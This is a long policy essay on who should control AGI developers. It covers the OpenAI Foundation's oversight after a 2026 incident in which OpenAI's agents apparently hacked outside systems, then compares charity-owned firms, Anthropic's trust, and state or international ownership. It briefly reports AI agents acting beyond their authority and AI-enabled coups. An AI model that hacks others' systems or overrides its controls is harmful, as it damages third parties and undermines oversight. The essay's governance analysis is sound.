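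In October, OpenAI was in a public dispute with some of those investigators. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had dismissed safety staff involved in the investigation. Three former employees answered allegations about their dismissals in a published letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. A committee overseeing the investigation would want to hear both sides, preferably from the former employees themselves, and OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the committee did.

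There is a similar dispute about the team that assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). *OpenAI Report Card* counts the team as dissolved without mentioning the denial. Whoever is right, a change to such a team around the time of the attack is the sort of decision the SSC ought to have reviewed.

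### Who ordered the pauses?

After the attack, in August, OpenAI paused some of the training and evaluation of its upcoming model, Astra, which was approaching the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classifies as critical under its own rules. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. In November it described a broader pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it now monitored all internal use of models with access to tools (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026)).

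These pauses show that OpenAI can stop expensive work, but not that the Foundation can force it to, because the public accounts describe the pauses as the company's decisions and leave the SSC's part unclear. By then, managers had their own reasons to be careful. California was investigating, other companies were checking whether OpenAI's agents had entered their systems, and a second attack would have been a commercial disaster. An investor-owned developer might have paused for the same reasons.

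Not For Private Gain found that, before the attack, the SSC could have taken on a promised update to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The April 2025 version said that a later update would set out safeguards for models with critical abilities, to be ready before any model reached that level. OpenAI classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity before it had written that update. On August 18 it said that it would revise the policy and slow its training in the meantime.

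The SSC can act without waiting for the framework, because it can require safeguards even for a model that passes every threshold. But part-time directors probably rely on written standards more than full-time experts do. Without written standards, the committee has to decide what is safe enough while a finished model's release is on hold.

On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The restructuring agreements don't require this. The assessments could give the SSC some of the expertise the Foundation hasn't hired, provided the assessors can take their findings directly to the committee, including ones OpenAI's managers dislike.

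### The missing report and California's lawsuit

The agreements require OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Delaware law doesn't require PBCs to report publicly, so this was a concession. Not For Private Gain found no report by early September 2026, and none appears to have come out by early December, after the first anniversary of the restructuring on October 28. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time, but a much longer wait would be hard to reconcile with "at least annually".

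The report would be the natural place to answer several of the questions above. Not For Private Gain calls for it to explain how the SSC has used its authority, what staff it has, what it knew before the attack, and whether OpenAI still stands by the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment. The memorandum doesn't require any of these details, so OpenAI could satisfy its wording with a report that covers only good news, such as medical research and free accounts for teachers.

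California's courts may reveal more than the Foundation has so far. Bonta's investigation led to the lawsuit of November 16. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the lawsuit and asked the court to order monitoring and secure test environments and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI". No court has ruled on the allegations.

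The lawsuit's claims of public nuisance and unfair competition don't depend on the memorandum, so winning them wouldn't settle whether OpenAI has kept its promises as a charity. But lawyers on both sides will probably exchange documents about who knew what before July, and these could show whether the SSC received a warning or managers decided not to send one. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the whole industry, and attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have asked OpenAI for information about the attack (CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*).

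### Would the Foundation's control survive a stock-market listing?

The memorandum has no provision that ends the rights of Class N stock when OpenAI lists its shares. The same terms would apply to new investors as to current ones. OpenAI Group would also need the Foundation's approval to create new shares that can vote on directors, apart from the exception for Class B stock. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows that a public company can let a body with no financial interest elect most of its board.

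The Foundation's control therefore survives by default, but its directors could agree to change it. Banks preparing the offering might tell them that the shares would sell for more if ordinary shareholders could elect part of the board. Nine of the eleven directors also sit on the board of the company that would be raising the money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep all its Class N powers after a listing.

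The critics ask for the same assurance about the SSC's approval right. That right comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which the two could amend without changing the Class N stock. They would have to send any material amendment to Bonta's office promptly and give it advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum doesn't specify how much notice.

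Giving up the Class N stock would presumably count as a change of control and require the full 21 days' notice. If an ordinary majority is enough, six directors could approve it, and all six could be members of OpenAI Group's board. Bonta's office would have three weeks to study the deal and, if necessary, ask a judge to stop it. The three weeks begin only when the office has received all the material facts, so directors who tried to rush the decision with an incomplete notice would give the state more time to prepare its case.

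## How have charities that own businesses behaved in other industries?

The OpenAI Foundation has had its present powers only since October 2025, whereas Denmark's Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since 1882. Most of the evidence on how charities use such control comes from Danish companies, American hospitals and a few disputed deals. None of it comes from an industry where one mistake could kill millions of people, so it is better evidence of how such boards behave than of how safe AGI would be under their control.

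### Denmark's foundation-owned companies

A Danish industrial foundation is a nonprofit with a controlling stake in a company, usually because the company's founder irrevocably gave it his shares late in life. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the shipping group Maersk. The foundations' directors usually choose their own successors, earn about $13,000 a year on average and receive no share options. The form is rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares.

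Foundation-owned Danish companies have on average been about as profitable as other Danish companies, even though they would be expected to be wasteful because no shareholders can remove the people in charge. Hansmann and Thomsen note that foreign buyers often take over the most profitable investor-owned companies, which then drop out of the comparison. They add that foundation-owned companies may also look profitable because they can afford only their best projects, and that the smaller ones tend to do worse than their competitors. Thomsen (2026) still calls the evidence on economic performance sparse.

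There is more evidence on how long foundation-owned companies survive. In *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) followed 394 of them from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies a year. They estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned companies survive past age 40, compared with 10 percent of other companies.

Part of this gap comes from when foundations are set up. A founder might set one up some 30 years after starting the company, so a company that fails in its first decade never becomes foundation-owned. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached age 30. Of these, about 70 percent of the foundation-owned ones were still operating at age 60, compared with 20 percent of the others.

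Even this doesn't prove that foundation ownership is why the companies survived, because founders may choose a foundation for companies that were already likely to last. Foundation-owned companies also weren't reliably less likely to close or merge than family-owned ones, so having a committed owner may matter more than whether that owner is a charity.

Foundation-owned companies borrowed less than others, which helps a company get through a bad year. Shareholders' money paid for 52 percent of their assets, against 42 percent at other companies. But they scored only slightly higher on an index of long-term behaviour that runs from 0 to 1, with 0.48 against 0.46. Among companies with at least 100 employees, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on investment after the researchers adjusted for size and industry, although the data on research spending were poor.

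This kind of patient capital would suit a board that wanted to delay an AI model. But Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their own growth, which OpenAI can't.

The Danish foundations also have an easier task than OpenAI's nonprofit. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the continuation of the company first and charity second, so the company's survival counts as success. OpenAI's mission could require its business to stop, and in that case keeping the company going would violate the mission.

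These studies also couldn't show whether foundation ownership prevents disasters. In an invented example, an ordinary company has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and foundation ownership halves that chance. Ten years of records on 394 companies would contain, on average, about 0.4 catastrophes if the companies were ordinary and 0.2 if foundations owned them. Researchers would most likely see none in either case.

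The researchers also had a financial connection to their subject. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for the project. The Carlsberg Foundation later gave Thomsen about a million kroner for related work, according to its *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020). This is a good reason for other people to repeat the studies, though the researchers themselves raised the doubts about selection.

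### How far apart should the two boards be?

Hansmann and Thomsen also asked why some foundations oversee their companies better than others. They gave 110 Danish foundations a score from 0 to 5 based on features such as separate offices, outside shareholders and few directors shared with the company. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, which is a lot when the average return is 5 percent.

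Foundation-owned companies earned 6.4 percent on their assets when no more than two of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and 3.8 percent when three or more did. Companies did best when at least one of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter of them, sat on both boards, which usually meant one or two people.

Results were poor where the foundation and its company shared no directors, which supports sharing one or two, but not the nine out of eleven shared at OpenAI. OpenAI's heavy overlap isn't unusual, since 39 percent of the Danish foundations had boards that overlapped completely with their companies'.

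Profitable companies can more easily afford outside directors and a second office, so the higher profits may have come first. Hansmann and Thomsen tested this with 1998 records for 84 of the companies. A high score in 1998 predicted high profits in 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 didn't predict a high score later. This is fairly good evidence that the structure affected profits, although it relies on a single early year. Hansmann and Thomsen think the gap between 6.4 and 3.8 percent is too large for the boards to have caused all of it, and when they tested separate boards apart from the other features, the evidence for an effect was only marginal.

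Companies owned by foundations with high scores also changed chief executives more often, particularly when profits were poor. This is encouraging for charity control, because OpenAI's board failed to replace its chief executive in 2023. But the Danish boards could point to a profit figure that everyone accepted, and a board that doubts its chief executive's honesty or a model's safety has no such number to show the staff.

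Danish companies were less profitable when the foundation that owned them had its own full-time chief executive, which is a difficulty for critics who want the OpenAI Foundation to appoint one. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the chief executive may come to identify with the company and push the foundation's board to do the same. Someone hired specifically to check on safety might behave differently, but the risk is worth considering when writing the job description.

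### When foundations owned banks

Danish banks are the closest parallel to the problem of rare, severe losses, since a bank can profit from risky loans for years and then fail in a single crisis. A 1988 law let cooperative savings banks become companies controlled by foundations. Hansmann and Thomsen count 17 that did so, of which only six survived to 2009. Some took excessive risks and failed in the 2008 financial crisis, partly because the foundations' directors had monitored them badly.

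Danish law had required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Parliament dropped this rule in 2011, after the failures and after seeing early results from Hansmann and Thomsen's research. Another explanation Hansmann and Thomsen offer is that these foundations had no admired founder whose work the directors felt bound to protect. Like the bank foundations, OpenAI's Foundation has a board that overlaps with its company's, but it has a founding purpose that its directors could identify with.

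The Danish bank failures show that removing investors' control isn't enough to make a company cautious. The failed banks had sold some shares to the public, but no outside shareholder could overrule the foundations, and the banks still took big risks. The failures can't show that foundations made matters worse, because many investor-owned banks also failed in 2008.

### What nonprofit hospitals do for money

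In the United States, charities, investors and governments all run hospitals, so they are easier to compare. In 1990 California changed Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to give large extra payments to hospitals that treated a disproportionate share of poor patients. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) found that nonprofit hospitals responded to the money just as strongly as for-profit ones. Duggan concluded that nonprofit managers were "no more altruistic" than those at for-profit hospitals, and that the extra spending hadn't improved the health of the poor.

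Only the government hospitals stood out. Duggan attributed this to their "soft budget constraint", meaning that the public body behind a hospital can cover its losses and can also cut its own contribution when other money arrives. According to *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, NBER's summary of the study, public and private hospitals differed much more than the two kinds of private hospital did from each other.

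This is stronger causal evidence than the Danish studies offer, because the same policy change affected all three kinds of hospital at once. It is also discouraging, since the nonprofits' charitable purpose seems to have made little difference to what they did. But California was paying hospitals to do something that charities were supposed to do anyway, so the policy didn't test whether a nonprofit would turn down a profitable opportunity that conflicted with its purpose, as an AGI charity might have to.

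Jill Horwitz, who later criticised OpenAI's restructuring plan, studied which services urban American hospitals offered between 1988 and 2000. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (2005), she sorted more than 30 services by profitability. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer the profitable services, government hospitals were the most likely to offer the unprofitable ones, and nonprofits often fell in between. For-profits also responded more to changes in a service's profitability. She thought the hospitals' different objectives explained this better than differences in their access to capital.

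Duggan and Horwitz could both be right. He studied one large payment in one state, while she studied a range of services across the country. Nonprofits may keep offering some unprofitable services in ordinary times and still act like for-profits when enough money is at stake. That would be a bad sign for nonprofit control of AGI, where far more money is at stake than in any hospital.

Horwitz and Austin Nichols found a similar pattern in newer data, but they couldn't say which kind of hospital offered the better mix of services, according to Medical Economics. They also found that nonprofit and government hospitals favored profitable services more where for-profits had a larger share of the market, according to Healthcare Dive. This may be because for-profits choose places where those services are in demand. But if competition is the cause, a charity in a market full of investor-owned AI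 developers would probably behave more like them.

Studying hospitals that change owners should be a better test of the effect of ownership than comparing different hospitals, because the building and the neighbourhood stay the same. Cutler and Horwitz examined two nonprofit conversions to for-profit ownership, Wesley Medical Center and the HealthOne system in Denver, but two cases are too few to separate the effect of ownership from everything else that changed.

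Duggan and other researchers have since studied what happens when government hospitals are privatised. The privatised hospitals treat fewer Medicaid patients, and so do neighbouring hospitals, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Duggan blames financial strain more than greed. The study suggests that a change of owner at one organisation can affect how its competitors behave, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if OpenAI's Foundation gave up control, because it isn't about charities becoming investor-owned.

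### Blue Cross of California

In the early 1990s, Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, did something similar to what OpenAI did in 2019. It moved most of its private insurance business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, sold shares to the public for $517 million, and kept about 80 percent of the company. The Los Angeles Times (1993) explained that state law required a nonprofit that became a for-profit business to give its full value to charity over time. But *WellPoint Health Networks Inc* points out that the nonprofit hadn't formally converted, because it still existed and only its business had moved.

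According to Consumer Reports (2013), California first approved the Blue Cross deal without any formal distribution to charity, then decided in 1994 that it had failed to protect the nonprofit's assets. Gary Mendoza, the state's corporations commissioner, rejected Blue Cross's offer of $100 million. Blue Cross eventually gave more than $3.2 billion to two new health foundations.

Mendoza's office had hired independent consultants to value the company, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). He also had leverage because WellPoint needed his approval for a $1.89 billion merger. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that one of the foundations would start with eleven new directors and nine from Blue Cross, and that his department could reject some of the nominees.

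The settlement preserved the charity's wealth but not its control of the insurer. One of the two foundations, The California Endowment, still has more than $3 billion, while WellPoint continued as a for-profit company. The $3.2 billion is what the public received for the business, and it doesn't measure whether WellPoint's customers were better or worse off afterwards.

OpenAI proposed a similar exchange in December 2024. The exchange may be reasonable for a health insurer, because a foundation can at least pay for clinics to help people whom a for-profit insurer treats badly, but no grant could undo a disaster caused by AGI.

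Gray (2003) counted conversions of Blue Cross or Blue Shield insurers in more than a dozen states, but Maryland and Kansas rejected proposed conversions.

### The Hershey sale

In Pennsylvania, the state stopped a charity from giving up control of a business. The Milton Hershey School Trust supports a school that the chocolate maker's founder set up for orphans. In 2002 the trust's controlling stake in the Hershey Company made up about half of its assets, and in July the trustees announced that they would sell the stake to diversify. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would harm the local community and obtained a preliminary injunction. The trustees soon abandoned the sale, and the share price fell to $65.

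In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) used an event study, which compares a share's price movements with those expected from the wider market. They estimated that blocking the sale of Hershey destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, and concluded that the trust's control was bad for the company. Hansmann and Thomsen reply that this was one incident at one company, and that Hershey's shares strongly outperformed both its industry and the Dow Jones index over the surrounding four years.

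A company can do well under a charity and still be worth more to a buyer. The buyer might manage it better, but might also merge it with a competitor or close factories in the town. Investors would count any of these as a gain, so we can't tell from the share price how much of the $2.7 billion would have come at someone else's expense. The same would apply to any rise in OpenAI's value if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock.

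In the Hershey case, the attorney general told the court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts". Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls his handling of the case outrageous, because the founder had meant his wealth for the orphans first. His argument would be more plausible against OpenAI's Foundation, whose stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity. But the case shows that an attorney general can use a charity's control of a business to protect local interests.

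### Who else was checking?

Mendoza and Pennsylvania's attorney general could step in because each faced a large, public transaction. Denmark's regulator supervises foundations continuously but lightly. It checks that they follow the law and their charters, but it has no say in business decisions and can replace directors only after gross violations. A proposed European model law would require foundation boards to have at least three members, oversee their subsidiaries and disclose deals with related parties (Philea, 2026). Rules like these are better suited to catching a director's conflict of interest than a dangerous product.

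Foundation-owned companies have mostly relied on other authorities to catch dangerous products. Novo Nordisk can't sell a new medicine until drug regulators approve it, whoever owns the company. Hospitals need licences, and insurers have to show state officials that they can pay claims. These outside checks probably explain part of the good record of charities that own businesses. The United States has no general requirement that AI developers get official approval before releasing a model, so OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has to make safety judgements that Novo Nordisk's foundation can largely leave to drug regulators.

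## Would a trust, a government or an international body be a safer holder?

Drug regulators can overrule Novo Nordisk because a legislature gave them that power, and voters can replace the legislature. Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation's board votes on its members. Critics therefore object that such a board has no right to take risks for everyone, however careful it is.

This legitimacy objection is about consent. A surgeon who operates on a stranger without his consent wrongs him even if the operation goes well. Similarly, a board that releases a system with a 1 percent chance of killing millions of people wrongs them by imposing a risk they never agreed to, even if no one is harmed.

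OpenAI has conceded much of this. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that it wanted the governance of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared". In *Governance of superintelligence*, an essay about AI far more capable than people, it added that people around the world should democratically decide the limits for AI systems, but that it didn't yet know how to design a process for doing so.

The usual reply is that investors and founders have no better claim. Buying a share entitles someone to part of a company's profit, but it's hard to see how it could entitle them to risk strangers' lives. Founders can claim expertise, and Anthropic's share prospectus calls its seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That may be true, but the claim comes from the founders' own company. A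 charity's directors at least have a legal duty to a public purpose. Still, this reply covers only private owners, and a government might be better placed.

Companies also often impose risks on strangers without holding a vote. An airline flies over towns whose residents never agreed to it, and few people think this is illegitimate, because elected governments license the planes and the pilots. On this view, a company gets its permission from rules made by people the public can vote out. An AGI developer lacks that permission mainly because there are so few rules, and changing its owner wouldn't create them.

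### Could the public have a say in a private board?

A board could ask the public before it decides. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of doing this. The same year, Anthropic and a research group, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. Anthropic trained a model on the public's rules, which shows that a company can turn public answers into a working product. But the participants all came from one country, they judged how a chatbot should behave and not whether anyone should build a more powerful one, and Anthropic was free to ignore them.

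A panel for humanity, with 100 people drawn by lot from the whole world, would look very different. About four would be American and about 35 would come from India or China. The organisers of the Global Assembly, a citizens' panel on climate change, tried something like this in 2021. Such a panel couldn't easily judge a particular release, which may depend on secret test results and require a decision within days. It could give a view on how much risk is tolerable, which needs less technical knowledge and changes more slowly.

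Publicly appointed directors could vote on a company's decisions as well as advise on them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies with private shareholders, each had 18 board seats, of which the president could fill five. President George W. Bush stopped filling them in 2004, and in 2008 the government had to rescue both companies. Because the seats were empty, we can't tell whether public directors would have made the companies more careful. But public seats provide little oversight when the politician responsible doesn't want to fill them.

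Long terms can give appointees some independence. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve terms of up to 14 years, so one president can't easily choose them all. Even so, President Trump tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, in August 2025. Directors appointed by the US government would also have no mandate from anyone outside the United States.

The main candidates for holding control differ on several points:

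| Holder | Who appoints the people in charge | Who can remove them | What they must pursue | Who can enforce this | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Sitting directors | Fellow directors, or a court | The charitable mission | Attorneys general | Its wealth in OpenAI shares; staff and investors |
| Anthropic's trust | Sitting trustees | Fellow trustees | Anthropic's public benefit purpose | The company and some large stockholders | Founders, who can limit its power |
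| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Long-term value for stockholders | Shareholders | Profit |
| State laboratory | The government | The government, and indirectly voters | Whatever the law sets | Courts and the legislature | Elections, secrecy and military rivalry |
| International laboratory | Member states | Member states | A treaty | Member states | Large members that can leave or stop paying |

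The charity and the trust have similar entries in the first column, so the legitimacy objection applies to both, but they have quite different powers over the business.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and gave a separate trust, with up to five trustees, a growing say over its board. The trust is meant to hold the company to its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

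The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 shows that the trust has less control over the company's board than the usual summary suggests. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, rather than the four usually cited, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee. Stock-exchange rules would normally require it to consist of independent directors, but Anthropic plans to use an exemption, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

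Suppose the trustees became convinced that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they couldn't halt the release. They couldn't dismiss Amodei either; NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. They could advise the board, which Anthropic describes as part of their job, and they could replace their three directors with people who shared their worry. If the seventh director then sided with the three the founders had chosen, the trust's directors would lose four to three.

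Those directors would also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They have to balance stockholders' returns against the public benefit even on safety questions, whereas OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on those questions. A director chosen by the trust could therefore vote for a risky release without breaking any rule.

Anthropic limited the trust's power deliberately. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. But she said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that stability was a key aim. The trustees must act through directors, which may reassure investors but would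 slow the trustees in an emergency.

The trust is better designed than the OpenAI Foundation in two respects. It has no financial stake, so it loses no money from a delay. It is also separate from the board it helps to choose, while nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees and joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, so he has seen both arrangements from inside.

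### Who can overrule the trustees?

A trust that nobody could change would be dangerous if its trustees were foolish or corrupt. But if stockholders could change it easily, it would protect the public only until doing so cost them money. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, was more reassuring about the trust's stock. It interpreted the certificate to mean that the stock lasts until the trust gives it up, and that Anthropic can't take away the stock's powers before then.

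The certificate in force before the listing allowed large majorities to change the arrangement. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its claims, lists two routes, one requiring the support of at least 75 percent of the founders' voting stock and the other 85 percent of all voting power. This is weak evidence for a legal rule, but the figures are consistent with the complaint that stockholders could overrule the trust.

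The October 2026 prospectus kept a similar way to overrule the trust. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can do so if they have the employees' support. Employees would vote through a special class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is a safeguard because the most votes would go to those who had promised to give away the most money, though they might still care a great deal about winning the race to AGI. The founders' special share eventually expires, and the trust would then be much more powerful.

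Ordinary investors have little part in any of this, as Anthropic warned them in its prospectus. It also told them that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, and that its decisions could conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". "Long-term" matters here because an ordinary company's directors couldn't knowingly accept a long-term loss.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus also warned that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted takeover or remove directors, and that the trust and the founders might have different interests from other shareholders. The company gave the public no guarantee either, saying "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

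Nothing public shows how the trust would behave in a serious disagreement with the founders. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to "business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. This is good evidence that the company will make some sacrifices for safety, but the public accounts credit the company and don't mention the trustees. The trust is untested as long as it agrees with the founders, as is a charity's board that has never had to refuse a valuable product.

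### DeepMind, xAI and LawZero

DeepMind, a London AI company, tried to gain independent oversight after selling itself to Google in 2014. According to a 2019 article in *1843*, The Economist's magazine, the two companies had signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The founders later sought more autonomy from Google, including a legal structure like those that nonprofits use, but The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

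DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google owned its shares and paid for its research. In 2019 Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have refused to sell without binding terms, but after the sale they could only leave and give up the computers and colleagues they had sold the company to get. This doesn't show that Google has been a careless owner. Under Google, DeepMind gave scientists free access to its predictions of protein structures, though a charity might well have done the same. But DeepMind's founders thought no single company should control AGI, and they were unable to arrange otherwise.

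Elon Musk's xAI made a public commitment when he founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, about three months before Musk sued OpenAI in federal court for abandoning its own mission. Few people noticed the change, and a year later OpenAI's lawyers were still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation in their letter to California's attorney general.

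Delaware has also made it easier to give up PBC status. Since 2020, a simple majority of the shares has been enough to do so unless the company's certificate requires more, although the board normally has to propose the change first. Directors chosen by the trust could refuse to propose it at Anthropic, but no outside body seems to have been able to object at xAI. PBC status is therefore fairly weak protection unless someone other than the owners can block its removal.

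LawZero avoids this problem by having no commercial arm. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Other developers could use it as a guardrail that would estimate the chance of an AI agent's proposed action causing harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

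LawZero has no investors waiting for a return and no employees about to sell shares, so its board could cancel a project without provoking the kind of revolt OpenAI's board faced. However, in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI was losing money fast enough to use up $30 million in about six hours. LawZero can study how to make AI safer, and its guardrail may prove useful, but LawZero can't make OpenAI or Google install the guardrail. If its research ever pointed to a safe way of building AGI, LawZero would need vast computing power and would face the choice OpenAI faced in 2019.

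### Should a government own it?

A government could pay for AGI and has a better claim to decide for the public. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an influential essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued for a government project. It argued that no start-up could protect its secrets from Chinese spies, and that superintelligence would matter so much to military power that it belonged under the same chain of command as nuclear weapons. Courts, Congress and elections could restrain a president in ways they couldn't restrain a private chief executive.

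Critics think this would be the most dangerous arrangement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals would see a national crash programme as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on the danger from the country's own leaders. A president who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to obey him, and many might refuse. If AI systems could do their work, he would no longer need them, and the checks Aschenbrenner relies on would be much weaker.

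Earlier in 2026, Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military use of its models (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The company wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. People who fear state power will be glad that a private company was able to refuse, while those who take the objection from legitimacy seriously may ask why a company should overrule an elected government on national defence. If the state had owned the developer, officials could have settled the question without needing an outside company's agreement.

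Public ownership doesn't reliably make an organisation follow safety rules either. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned American facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be punished. Taxpayers, rather than shareholders, bear the cost when a regulator fines a city's waterworks, and the city's politicians may fight back. Water utilities differ from AI laboratories, but a regulator would probably find it even harder to punish a secret national AI project run by the president.

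### Would a public stake be enough?

A government can own part of a company without running it. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed that large companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, into a fund that would distribute money to American adults. If a company paid entirely in new shares and the fund never sold any, this fund, created by voters, would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years. That is nearly as large as the stake the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025.

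Such a stake brings a share of the profits but not necessarily any control. When the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it received no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake could also make the government a weaker regulator, because a rule that lowered the company's share price would lower the value of the public's own holding. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought the promotion was interfering with the regulation.

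A golden share does the opposite, giving a government a veto without requiring a large investment. The US government acquired one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. According to The Wall Street Journal, officials used it within three months to keep steel processing going at a plant in Illinois. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of dangerous models. The steel case shows that a government will use such a veto quickly, but it used this one to protect local jobs. A president might use a veto over AI to demand an earlier release or favours for an ally.

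### An international laboratory

No national government can represent everyone an AGI might harm. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more inclusive holder, an international laboratory. Governments would ban everyone else in the world from developing the most advanced AI. With no competitors, the laboratory could work slowly. Member states would share the benefits, which would give them a reason to enforce the ban at home.

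People often compare an international AGI laboratory to CERN, the European centre for particle physics. CERN shows that governments can run an expensive scientific institution together for decades, but it has to make its results public and doesn't do military work. An AGI laboratory might have to keep its most important findings secret because they could be turned into weapons, and its member governments would then be trying to share those secrets with countries they spy on.

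The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten the world. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mostly inspects facilities that others own. OpenAI suggested a similar agency for superintelligence in 2023. Countries are more likely to accept inspectors than to hand over their laboratories, so a workable international body would probably look more like a regulator than an owner.

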